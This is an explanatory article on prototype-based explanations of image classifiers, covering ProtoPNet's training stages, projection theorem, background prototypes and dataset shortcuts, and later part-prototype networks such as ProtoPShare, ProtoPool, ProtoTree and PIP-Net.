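# Prototypical image patches as explanations of how vision models separate classes

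## What a prototypical patch is

A prototypical patch is a small piece of a training image, such as the striped head of one particular sparrow, that a method shows to a person to represent a class or one feature of it. Such methods help explain image classifiers, which are programs that assign a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers about why a photograph of a sparrow was labeled "sparrow". With a patch, the person can understand the classification as a comparison between part of the new photograph and a similar part of a training image.

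### From an image to a grid of vectors

The network receives a colour photograph as three numbers for every pixel. The backbone, which makes up most of the network, converts these numbers into a coarse grid. Each cell of the grid holds a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called a latent patch. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues resized photographs of birds to 224 by 224 pixels, and the backbone of their network, ProtoPNet, converted each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. About 150,000 input numbers became 49 latent patches, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version.

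ProtoPNet's backbone is a convolutional network, which shrinks the grid layer by layer. A vision transformer instead cuts the image up at the start. The transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) divides an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ squares of side $P$ (196 for a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel squares). It flattens each square into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position. With either design, people usually treat a latent patch as a description of the region at the same place in the image, although its receptive field, the pixels that can influence it, often covers much more.

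An embedding is a vector that a network computes to represent an image or part of one, and the latent space is the space that contains these vectors. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in a vector. Training adjusts the backbone until the vectors help separate the classes, and the hope behind every method in this field is that image patches that look alike to a person end up close together in the latent space.

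"Close" has two common meanings. The Euclidean distance between vectors $u$ and $v$ is the length of the straight line between them, and the cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can change which patch counts as the nearest. For example, $u = (3,4)$ is closer to $(4,3)$ than to $(6,8)$ by Euclidean distance, at 1.4 against 5. But $(6,8)$ has the higher cosine similarity, at 1 against 0.96, because it points in the same direction as $u$. If every vector has length 1, both measures rank patches in the same order, since the squared distance then equals $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

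### Two families of methods

Some networks classify an image by measuring how close it is to each of a set of stored vectors, called prototypes, and computing the class scores from those measurements. A network that does this with parts of images is called a part-prototype network. Post-hoc methods instead choose patches to explain an already trained classifier, which never compared anything with those patches itself. They run training images through the classifier's backbone, collect the embeddings, and select patches by a rule such as clustering or nearest-neighbour search.

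Builders of prototype networks emphasise this difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, argue that a post-hoc explanation requires its own modelling, and that one can easily produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of the same classification, none of them correct. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, cite a case from climate science in which several post-hoc methods gave inconsistent explanations of the same network. These criticisms were mostly aimed at heat maps and synthesised images. They also apply partly to retrieved patches, which are pieces of real photographs but are still selected by a rule from outside the classifier.

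Post-hoc methods have the advantage of working on the model that people actually use, with no need to train a different one. Part-prototype networks are also not fully transparent. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), which examines three such networks, describes them as learning an embedding space on top of a feature extractor that is often itself a pre-trained black box. The design guarantees that a comparison between vectors contributed to the output, but not that the two pieces of image a person sees resemble each other in the respect that brought the vectors close.

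The word "prototype" also has different meanings in different work. Li and colleagues use it for something that lies very close to a real training example. In few-shot learning, where a model must learn a class from a handful of examples, a prototype is typically the average of those examples' embeddings, which need not correspond to any recognizable image.

### From visual words to pieces of photographs

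Describing images by a stock of recurring pieces predates deep learning. *Video Google* (Sivic and Zisserman, 2003) searched a feature film for an object the way one searches text for a word. The program found about 1,600 distinctive regions in a frame and described each with SIFT, a hand-designed method that records the directions of brightness changes in 128 numbers. It grouped these descriptions into some 16,000 clusters, called "visual words". It then represented each frame by how often each word occurred in it and ranked frames by the cosine similarity of these counts. Words that occur throughout the film got less weight, and the program dropped the most frequent 5%, much as a text search ignores "the".

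In 2004, Csurka, Dance and colleagues applied the same kind of tally to classification in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*. They sorted 1,776 photographs into seven classes using 1,000 visual words and a simple probabilistic classifier, getting 76% of faces right but only 44% of buildings. They warned that their visual words need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". Many visual words encode little more than an edge or a corner, so they are of little use in an explanation.

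Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, looked for larger patches, at least 80 pixels wide, that were both representative and discriminative. A representative patch occurs often enough in the visual world, and a discriminative one differs enough from the rest of it. Their algorithm clusters patches and trains a detector for each cluster to distinguish its patches from those in thousands of random photographs. It then runs the detectors on images held back from training and forms new clusters from each detector's five best hits. After four or five rounds the clusters settle, many of them on recognisable things such as horse legs.

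In *What Makes Paris Look like Paris?*, published the same year, Doersch, Singh and colleagues looked for patches that distinguish one city from eleven others, using about 10,000 street photographs per city. They sampled 25,000 patches from the city, found the 20 nearest neighbours of each in the whole collection, and kept the patches with the largest share of neighbours from the same city. A plain similarity measure gave poor matches. One Parisian street sign had a dark vertical bar along its edge, and every match had the bar too, although it has nothing to do with street signs. So they trained a detector for each remaining patch, in effect learning a separate similarity measure for it. For Paris, the method found balconies, railings and lampposts. For American cities it found few good patches, and some of those showed road tunnels or particular makes of car.

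All of this work described collections of images or supplied features to a classifier. Li and colleagues instead explained a classification by the comparison between the image and a set of prototypes. Their network has an encoder that compresses an image to a short vector and a decoder that turns vectors back into images. A layer between them computes the squared Euclidean distance from the encoded image to each prototype, and a weighted sum of these distances gives the class scores. Training penalizes wrong labels and bad reconstructions, as usual. It also includes a term that pulls every prototype towards some training image and another that pulls every training image towards some prototype. When Li and colleagues removed the term that keeps prototypes near training images, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

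On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 15 prototypes reached 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. For one test image of a "6", the three nearest prototypes were the three that look like sixes. Another prototype looks like a "2" but also had strong weights for "7" and "8", and it resembles a "7" when its tail is hidden.

These prototypes represented whole images and could only be visualized with the decoder. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder fails to produce realistic images when it is trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet does not use a decoder. Its prototypes are the size of a single latent patch, and during training the algorithm replaces each one with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same class, so each prototype can be shown as a piece of a real photograph.

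### Artefacts and shortcuts

An artefact is a trace of how people assembled a dataset that correlates with a class label but has nothing to do with the class. The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark for object recognition whose images came from the photo site Flickr. Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), found a copyright watermark at the bottom of about 20% of its horse pictures, and at least one photograph that a classifier labelled "horse" only because of the watermark. Samek and Müller note in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that organisers and participants had overlooked the watermark for years.

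A shortcut is a model's reliance on an artefact or other accidental cue. An artefact is in the data whether or not any model relies on it. Not every shortcut involves an artefact. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but fail on cows at the beach. The grass is not an artefact, because cows really do stand on grass and nobody made a mistake in collecting the photographs. The paper also describes a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. Combined with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, this let the network predict pneumonia fairly well.

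Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network could therefore sort them by shape, by number of white pixels or by position, and all three rules would score equally well on further pictures of the same kind. The network they trained had learned position, and it did no better than guessing on pictures with the positions changed.

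### Typical, distinguishing, used

A patch can be typical of a class, it can distinguish the class from others, and a model can depend on it. An invented example shows how these three properties differ. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of sheep, and somebody counts how many photographs of each animal show each of three features: grass, a broad bare muzzle, and the logo of a photographer who sold the collectors some of the cow pictures. The last two columns of the table follow from these counts.

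| Feature (invented figures) | Cow photographs | Sheep photographs | Cows among photographs with the feature | Accuracy of answering "cow" only when the feature is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90% | 80% | 53% | 55% |
| Muzzle | 70% | 2% | 97% | 84% |
| Logo | 15% | 0% | 100% | 57.5% |

Grass is the most typical patch in the cow photographs, but it is nearly useless for telling cows from sheep. Doersch and colleagues faced the same problem with pavements and parked cars, which are common both in Paris and elsewhere. The Eiffel Tower presented the opposite problem, because it is unmistakable but appeared in fewer than one in a million of their samples. The logo is a milder example of this second problem, since it is conclusive where it appears but is missing from 85% of the cow photographs. The muzzle is both common and distinguishing, so most people would want it as the prototypical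 patch.

These figures don't show what a classifier trained on the photographs relies on. Suppose that all 150 photographs with the logo also show a muzzle. One classifier outputs "cow" when it detects a muzzle, and another when it detects a muzzle or a logo. They agree on all 2,000 photographs, but if someone pastes the logo onto a sheep with no such muzzle, only the second outputs "cow". A more detailed table would not distinguish the classifiers, because they differ only on images outside the dataset. Somebody has to change an image and see whether the output changes. This was done with the horses, and *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts that the classifier failed once the watermark was gone.

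Training does not reliably steer a model to the most predictive feature, here the muzzle. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours were both correlated with the label, and the researchers varied the shapes' availability by changing their sizes. When the circle was four times as available as the square, ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, relied on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. The researchers also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water in the background. The bird indicated the label 99% of the time, yet as the background became more predictive, accuracy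 on birds with a mismatched background fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Removing parts of the background or its colour restored some of the accuracy.

In their theory, under several approximations, a wide two-layer network with standard nonlinear units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. Here $a$ is the strength with which the feature enters the input, and $\mu$ measures how far it separates the two classes, so that its predictivity is $\tfrac12\left(1+\operatorname{erf}(\mu/\sqrt2)\right)$. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu \approx 1.28$ and one of 85% to $\mu \approx 1.04$, so by this formula the network becomes more sensitive to the weaker predictor once that feature enters the input about 24% more strongly. A purely linear network does not have this bias. A logo looks the same in every photograph, while a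 muzzle appears at all angles and distances, so the logo's 57.5% against the muzzle's 84% does not guarantee that a network ignores the logo.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in domains where texture distinguishes the classes, such as tissue slides and textiles. The models based most of their decisions on a few coarse components of the image, although finer components predicted the label better.

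Researchers disagree about which cues photograph classifiers generally rely on. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still lists texture bias among the well-known shortcuts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected to the experiment behind this claim because it forced a choice between conflicting cues. When they suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn, they found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, while models for medical images relied on colour and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A small patch can show local shape, but local shape is not the outline of a whole animal, so part of the older claim may still hold.

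Other cues are not visible in a patch. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines how vision models pick up traces that the camera leaves in an image, and it cites evidence that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also rely on frequency patterns. A person who looks at a patch containing such a trace sees only the muzzle or the grass.

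## How ProtoPNet learns a set of patches for each class

ProtoPNet gives every class the same number of prototypes. Chen and colleagues used ten per class and developed the network mainly on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, so it had 2,000 prototypes. It learned them from species labels alone, without anyone marking where a bird's head or wing was.

### One photograph through the trained network

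The backbone starts as a standard convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues tried six such networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. To each they added two small layers that recompute the vector in each grid cell independently of its neighbours. The resulting network turns a 224-pixel photograph into the 7 by 7 grid of latent patches described earlier.

For each prototype, the network computes the squared Euclidean distance $d^2$ to all 49 latent patches and converts each distance into a similarity score:

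$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and natural logarithms, a squared distance of 0.02 gives $\log(1.02/0.0201) \approx 3.93$, and a squared distance of 0.3 gives $\log(1.3/0.3001) \approx 1.47$. These are close to the scores in the paper's illustration, where a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

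A perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 scores about 0.1. The score changes fastest when the distance is near zero. Halving a squared distance of 0.02 raises the score by about 0.7, but halving a squared distance of 10 raises it by less than 0.1. A few very close matches can therefore outweigh many loose ones.

The 49 scores for one prototype form its similarity map. The network keeps only the largest score, so it doesn't matter where in the photograph the match occurs, and a second match adds nothing. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype networks, lists this inability to count matches as one of the design's limits.

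For each class, the last layer multiplies each of the 2,000 scores by a weight and adds up the products to get the class's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the difference between two classes' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

Chen and colleagues use a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker as their example, with the red-cockaded woodpecker as the rival species. Each product in the table is a similarity score times a class weight. The "everything else" column is the total minus the three products.

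| Species | Strongest prototype | Next | Next | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 | 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 | 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310 | 15.807 | 32.736 |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 × 1.046 = 2.565 | 2.125 × 1.091 = 2.318 | 1.945 × 1.069 = 2.079 | 9.924 | 16.886 |

The strongest match for the correct species is on the head, and the next strongest is on the wing. The correct species scores 15.85 higher than its rival, which makes it more than seven million times as probable. The figure displays only three prototypes, which supply about half of the correct species' total score.

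### Gradient descent with two extra costs

Training has three stages. In the gradient descent stage, the algorithm adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The last layer stays fixed during this stage. Its weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class, so a match with a cardinal prototype counts for "cardinal" and against the other 199 species.

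Write $D_i(\mathbf{p})$ for the squared distance from prototype $\mathbf{p}$ to the nearest latent patch of training image $i$, and $\mathbf{P}_{y_i}$ for the prototypes of that image's own class. The loss is

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep},$$

$$\text{Clst} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{\mathbf{p}\in \mathbf{P}_{y_i}} D_i(\mathbf{p}), \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{\mathbf{p}\notin \mathbf{P}_{y_i}} D_i(\mathbf{p}).$$

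CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The cluster cost, Clst, pushes every training image to have at least one latent patch close to at least one prototype of its own class. It doesn't require the image to match the class's other nine prototypes. The separation cost, Sep, has a minus sign, so it falls as the image gets further from the nearest prototype of any other class. Since that distance is a minimum over the whole grid, a low Sep requires all 49 latent patches to be far from all 1,990 prototypes of other classes.

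For a VGG-16 backbone, Chen and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1. They trained only the prototypes and the two added layers for five epochs (passes through the training set), then trained everything before the last layer for six more.

The separation cost was new, and is meant to favour features that distinguish a class over features that are only typical of it. To see how, suppose that in the previous section's invented example of cows and sheep, the cow class has a single prototype, and an image's squared distance from it is 0.1 if the image contains the prototype's feature and 2 if it doesn't.

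| Cow prototype placed on | Mean distance from cow photographs (cluster cost: lower is better) | Mean distance from sheep photographs (separation cost: higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Muzzle | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| Logo | 1.72 | 2.00 |

The cluster cost alone would put the prototype on grass, which 90% of the cow photographs contain. The separation cost penalizes grass because 80% of the sheep photographs also contain it. If the two costs have equal weight, a prototype on the muzzle has a much lower combined cost than one on grass.

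With weights of 1 and 0.1, grass still has the lower weighted total of these two costs. In this example, $\lambda_2$ would have to exceed about 0.26 to reverse the order. The cross-entropy and the fixed weights of the last layer must therefore also discourage the grass prototype. A sheep standing on grass would score 2.4 against it, which adds 2.4 to the "cow" logit and subtracts 1.2 from the "sheep" logit, and the cross-entropy penalises the resulting mistake. Chen and colleagues credit both mechanisms with steering prototypes towards features characteristic of one class.

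Neither mechanism prevents a prototype from matching an artefact, such as the photographer's logo. If the cow class had only one prototype, placing it on the logo would give a high cluster cost, since most cow photographs lack the logo. But each class has ten prototypes, and the cluster cost counts only the nearest. Once one prototype matches the muzzle, another can match the logo without raising the cluster cost. The separation cost favours the logo prototype because the logo appears only with cows, so no sheep photograph comes close to it.

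*Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) argues that the separation cost pushes the prototypes of different classes as far as possible from the boundary between them, and calls the results "trivial" prototypes. If so, the patches show easy cases of each species, and borderline cases might better show a person how the network tells two similar sparrows apart.

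### Projection onto real patches

After gradient descent, a prototype need not coincide with any part of a photograph. Projection is the step that ties it to one. If $Z_k$ is the set of all latent patches from the training photographs of class $k$, a prototype $\mathbf{p}$ of that class gives way to the member of $Z_k$ closest to it:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{new}} = \underset{\mathbf{z}\,\in\,Z_k}{\arg\min}\ \|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{z}\|.$$

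CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, so each prototype has roughly 1,500 candidates.

The gradient descent stage uses an enlarged training set that includes altered copies of the photographs. According to the instructions for the released code, *ProtoPNet* by Chen, Li and colleagues, projection should use the originals, so the patches people see come from unaltered photographs.

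Two prototypes can end up at the same latent patch. Chen and colleagues found this in a network's explanation of a common tern, where two of the three strongest prototypes were identical, each with a class weight of 1.323. They consider this harmless because the pair can be treated as a single prototype with a weight of 2.646. Still, ten prototypes may represent fewer than ten distinct patches. Later work suggests that a class needs far fewer than ten. In *This Looks Better than That* (2024), a retuned model reached 86.2% accuracy on uncropped CUB-200-2011 photographs with 253 prototypes for all 200 species.

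### How much the projection theorem guarantees

Moving a prototype changes every distance measured from it, so projection could spoil a network that had been working. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when this cannot happen. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly before projection, and projection moves each prototype only a short way compared with its distance from the image's nearest latent patch. Then the correct logit falls by at most $\Delta$, and no other logit rises by more than $\Delta$, where

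$$\Delta = m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big).$$

Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. If the correct class's score is at least $2\Delta$ above the next-highest score, the predicted label stays the same.

This condition is demanding. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ equals $2+\delta(1-\delta)$, which is always more than 2, so with ten prototypes per class $\Delta$ is more than $10\log 2 \approx 6.9$. The guarantee therefore applies only when the top logit leads the second by about 14. At that lead, the network already gives the correct species about a million times the probability of the next one.

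In practice the lead has to be larger than 14, because it gets close to 14 only when $\delta$ is close to 0 or 1, and at those extremes the theorem's conditions don't allow the prototypes of the wrong classes to move. These prototypes can move most at $\delta \approx 0.44$, where each may move by just under 20% of its distance from the image's nearest latent patch. The lead then has to be 16.2, so the woodpecker in the worked example, with a lead of 15.85, would fall slightly short. Chen and colleagues also show an image of a common tern whose logit for common tern is barely above its logit for black tern, and the theorem guarantees nothing for such an image.

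The theorem also assumes that the same latent patch stays nearest to each prototype after the move, and that the last layer's weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others. But at the first projection the weights for the other classes are −0.5, so the theorem describes a slightly different network.

The bound covers the worst case, in which all ten prototypes of a class shift in the unhelpful direction at once, so it does not show that projection does much damage. With one prototype per class, the necessary lead would be only about 1.4 to 1.6. The theorem explains why a small move should be safe, and the cluster cost helps to keep the moves small, but the evidence that a projected network works comes from its accuracy. Theory has not advanced much since ProtoPNet. Elhadri and colleagues find less theoretical analysis in recent papers than in early ones such as Chen and colleagues',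 and the existing analysis concerns only the properties of prototypes after projection.

### Refitting the last layer

With the backbone and the prototypes fixed, the algorithm then adjusts the weights of the last layer. Writing $w^{(k,j)}$ for the weight between prototype $j$ and class $k$, it minimises

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda\sum_{k}\,\sum_{j:\,\mathbf{p}_j\notin\mathbf{P}_k}\big|w^{(k,j)}\big|.$$

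The penalty applies only to weights between a prototype and a class other than its own, and it pushes them from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid explanations such as "this is a sparrow because it has nothing in common with a gull", which are hard to follow when there are 199 other species to rule out. With everything else fixed, the problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Optimizing the weights this way also raises accuracy.

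The order of the stages matters for the explanations. Changing the backbone after projection would alter the latent patches of the training photographs, so the stored prototypes would no longer equal them. Refitting the last layer changes neither the latent patches nor the prototypes. The stages can be repeated several times, but another projection must always follow gradient descent before anyone looks at the patches.

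### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same backbones trained without prototypes, using photographs cropped to the bird. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain backbone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
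| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest backbones and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. For DenseNet-121, the difference was about the size of the variation between runs. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, the difference was at most 3 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues improved accuracy by adding up the logits of three ProtoPNets with different backbones. The combined model reached 84.8% on cropped bird images, close to the 85.4% of the best competitor they list, which used labelled bird parts. Its explanation is still a sum of weighted similarities, but each species now has 30 prototypes.

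Cropping the photographs raised the accuracy of the networks built on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 by between 4 and 6 points. On full photographs, they got 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% individually and 80.8% together, while the best competitor got 86.5%. Cropping to a box around the bird removes much of the background before training begins, so the results on cropped photographs are weak evidence of how well the two costs alone would keep prototypes off the background.

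The original figures have not been easy to reproduce. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues describe part-prototype networks as highly sensitive to their training settings. The paper's *Appendix* (2026) reports a retest in which an automatic search chose the settings. With the original Euclidean distance, ProtoPNet got 69.2% on CUB-200-2011 with both VGG-19 and DenseNet-161 backbones, and 84.5% with a ResNet-50 previously trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Replacing the distance with cosine similarity raised all three results by 2 to 9 points.

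These numbers don't simply correct the old ones, because the retest used epochs a tenth as long as the original's, and the appendix suggests that the long original schedule probably helped the Euclidean version perform reasonably. Still, the 15-point gap between the backbones is larger than any effect of adding prototypes in the original table. Much of what a ProtoPNet can do seems to depend on what its backbone learned beforehand.

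### Prototypes that show background

Chen and colleagues retrieved the image patches closest to each prototype to see what it represented. For one prototype these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, for another the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and for a third the feet of a gull. They report that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same thing and mostly come from its own class.

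Some prototypes had neighbours from several classes, and these usually showed background. In one example, the green behind a downy woodpecker resembled the green behind a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. Chen and colleagues note that such a prototype is somewhat useful, since a green background makes a woodland bird more likely than a seabird. As with the cow on pasture, relying on the background can also cause mistakes, because many species live in woods.

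The paper's remedy is pruning. After projection, a program deletes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from mixed classes. This needs no human judgement, but the program tests for mixed neighbours rather than background, so it can keep a prototype that shows background or delete one that shows part of a bird. The second error can happen because similar species share parts. In another of the paper's examples, the wing of a yellow-bellied flycatcher closely matched wing prototypes of two vireos and an Acadian flycatcher, and a prototype of a wing like that could have mixed neighbours without showing any background.

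The opposite error, keeping a background prototype, is more serious for anyone looking for artefacts. If a background or watermark appears with only one class, the patches nearest to its prototype all come from that class, and the prototype passes the test. Pruning would therefore keep a prototype of a logo that appears only in cow images, although it would remove one of grass that appears with several classes. Elhadri and colleagues still count background prototypes among the known problems of early part-prototype networks, and attribute them to dataset biases.

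### What the claim of faithfulness covers

Chen and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanations are faithful because the network uses them to reach its decision. They write that patches retrieved afterwards from an ordinary network "do not participate in the actual model computation", so an explanation based on them may not match the decision.

The argument is sound for the final part of the computation, from the distances between vectors to the logits. Anyone with the similarity scores and the weights can recompute the woodpecker's total of 32.736. If the score for the head prototype had been 1 lower, the total would have been 1.180 lower. When a network mistook a Wilson's warbler for a prothonotary warbler, with a score of 18.698 against 15.979, Chen and colleagues could trace the mistake to particular prototypes on the wing and head. Projection also guarantees that each stored vector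 is the latent patch of an identifiable training photograph.

The argument doesn't cover the backbone, where most of the computation happens. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a match doesn't indicate whether shape, colour or texture caused it. They give three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but whether the third holds depends on training and could vary between trained networks.

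The argument does not cover the pictures either. To show a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of its values. It draws the box after the classification, and the box does not affect any logit, so it is a post-hoc explanation by Chen and colleagues' criterion. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) call the heat maps of ProtoPNet and its successors misleading, because a match can depend on the entire image rather than only the highlighted part.

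## How later networks changed what a prototype is

Most part-prototype networks after ProtoPNet still compare image parts with prototypes, but they change what a prototype is. Each change was meant to fix a particular defect, but some made another defect worse.

### Too many prototypes

Many of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes repeat each other. *Diverse by Design* (2026) gives the example of the American goldfinch, for which five prototypes show background and two show a wing. Prototypes also repeat across classes. Both the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler are mostly yellow, but ProtoPNet has to learn yellow feathers separately for each.

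ProtoPShare removes repetition after training. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, train a ProtoPNet and then merge its most similar prototypes in several rounds. Distance in the latent space is a poor guide to which prototypes are similar, because the separation cost pushes the prototypes of different classes apart even when they show the same thing. ProtoPShare instead compares the scores that two prototypes get on the training images. If $g(x,\mathbf p)$ is the score of image $x$ for prototype $\mathbf p$, the similarity of two prototypes is

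$$\frac{1}{\sum_{x}\big(g(x,\mathbf p)-g(x,\tilde{\mathbf p})\big)^2}.$$

To merge prototypes $\mathbf p$ and $\tilde{\mathbf p}$, the program deletes $\mathbf p$, lets its class use $\tilde{\mathbf p}$ instead, and adds the weights of $\mathbf p$ to those of $\tilde{\mathbf p}$. In the paper, one prototype replaced 18 prototypes from 17 classes, all showing a belly brighter than the wings.

With a ResNet-34 backbone, merging 2,000 prototypes down to 400 gave an accuracy of 74.7%. A ProtoPNet trained with only 400 prototypes from the start got 72.6%, while a full-sized one gets about 79%. Merging is therefore better than starting with fewer prototypes, but it still lowers accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

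Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, avoid most of that cost by letting training decide which classes share a prototype. Their network, ProtoPool, has a pool of 202 prototypes for all 200 species. Each class has up to ten slots, and each slot holds a list of numbers $q_1,\dots,q_M$ that say how strongly it favours each prototype in the pool. Gradient descent cannot adjust an outright choice of one prototype, so ProtoPool uses a gradual version called Gumbel-Softmax:

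$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((q_i+\eta_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\big((q_m+\eta_m)/\tau\big)}.$$

The $\eta_i$ are random noise. When the temperature $\tau$ is low, one $y_i$ is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. In each slot, every prototype starts with a probability of about 0.005, and by the end of training the slot is assigned a single prototype. An extra loss term penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same class. The 200 species have up to 2,000 slots in total, so about ten species can share each prototype on average.

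ProtoPool also changes the score by subtracting the similarity map's mean from its maximum. A prototype of foliage can match most of a woodland photograph, so the maximum and the mean are both high and the difference is small. In the paper's example of a black-and-white striped wing, the maximum is 6.10 and the mean is 0.52, so the wing's score falls only to 5.58. The change lowers the scores of extensive backgrounds but not of small artefacts, such as a logo in the corner of a photograph, which would score as well as the wing.

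With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3%, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet that had 1,655 prototypes left after pruning.

ProtoTree, from *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), arranges a similar number of prototypes in a decision tree, with one at each branching point. A match leads towards one branch and a failed match towards the other, until the path ends at a leaf that holds class scores. To follow a prediction, a person reads about eight comparisons instead of 2,000. However, a path may consist mainly of failed matches. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that such a tree could label a bird a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which many other species also lack.

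### Prototypes that mix different things

A small set of prototypes is quicker to read, but each prototype may be harder to understand. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) measured the purity of several networks' prototypes on CUB-200-2011, where people have marked the centre of each bird's body parts. They took each prototype's ten highest-scoring image patches and computed how often the same body part appeared. Average purity was 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.43 for ProtoPShare, 0.35 for ProtoPool and 0.13 for ProtoTree. The two networks with about 200 prototypes, ProtoPool and ProtoTree, had the lowest purity.

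A toy dataset in the same paper suggests why. In its clip-art scenes, two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. The backbone can satisfy ProtoPNet's cluster cost by giving suns and dogs nearly the same vector, so that a single prototype matches both. The classifier would then be perfectly accurate, but the prototype would make no sense to a person, who would expect one for the sun and another for the dog.

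PIP-Net is designed to prevent this by learning its prototypes before it uses any class labels. The backbone outputs $D$ numbers for each grid cell, and a softmax turns them into probabilities that the cell shows each of $D$ prototypes. A prototype is therefore one channel of the backbone's output rather than a vector stored for comparison. $D$ is 768 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, and 2,048 for ResNet-50.

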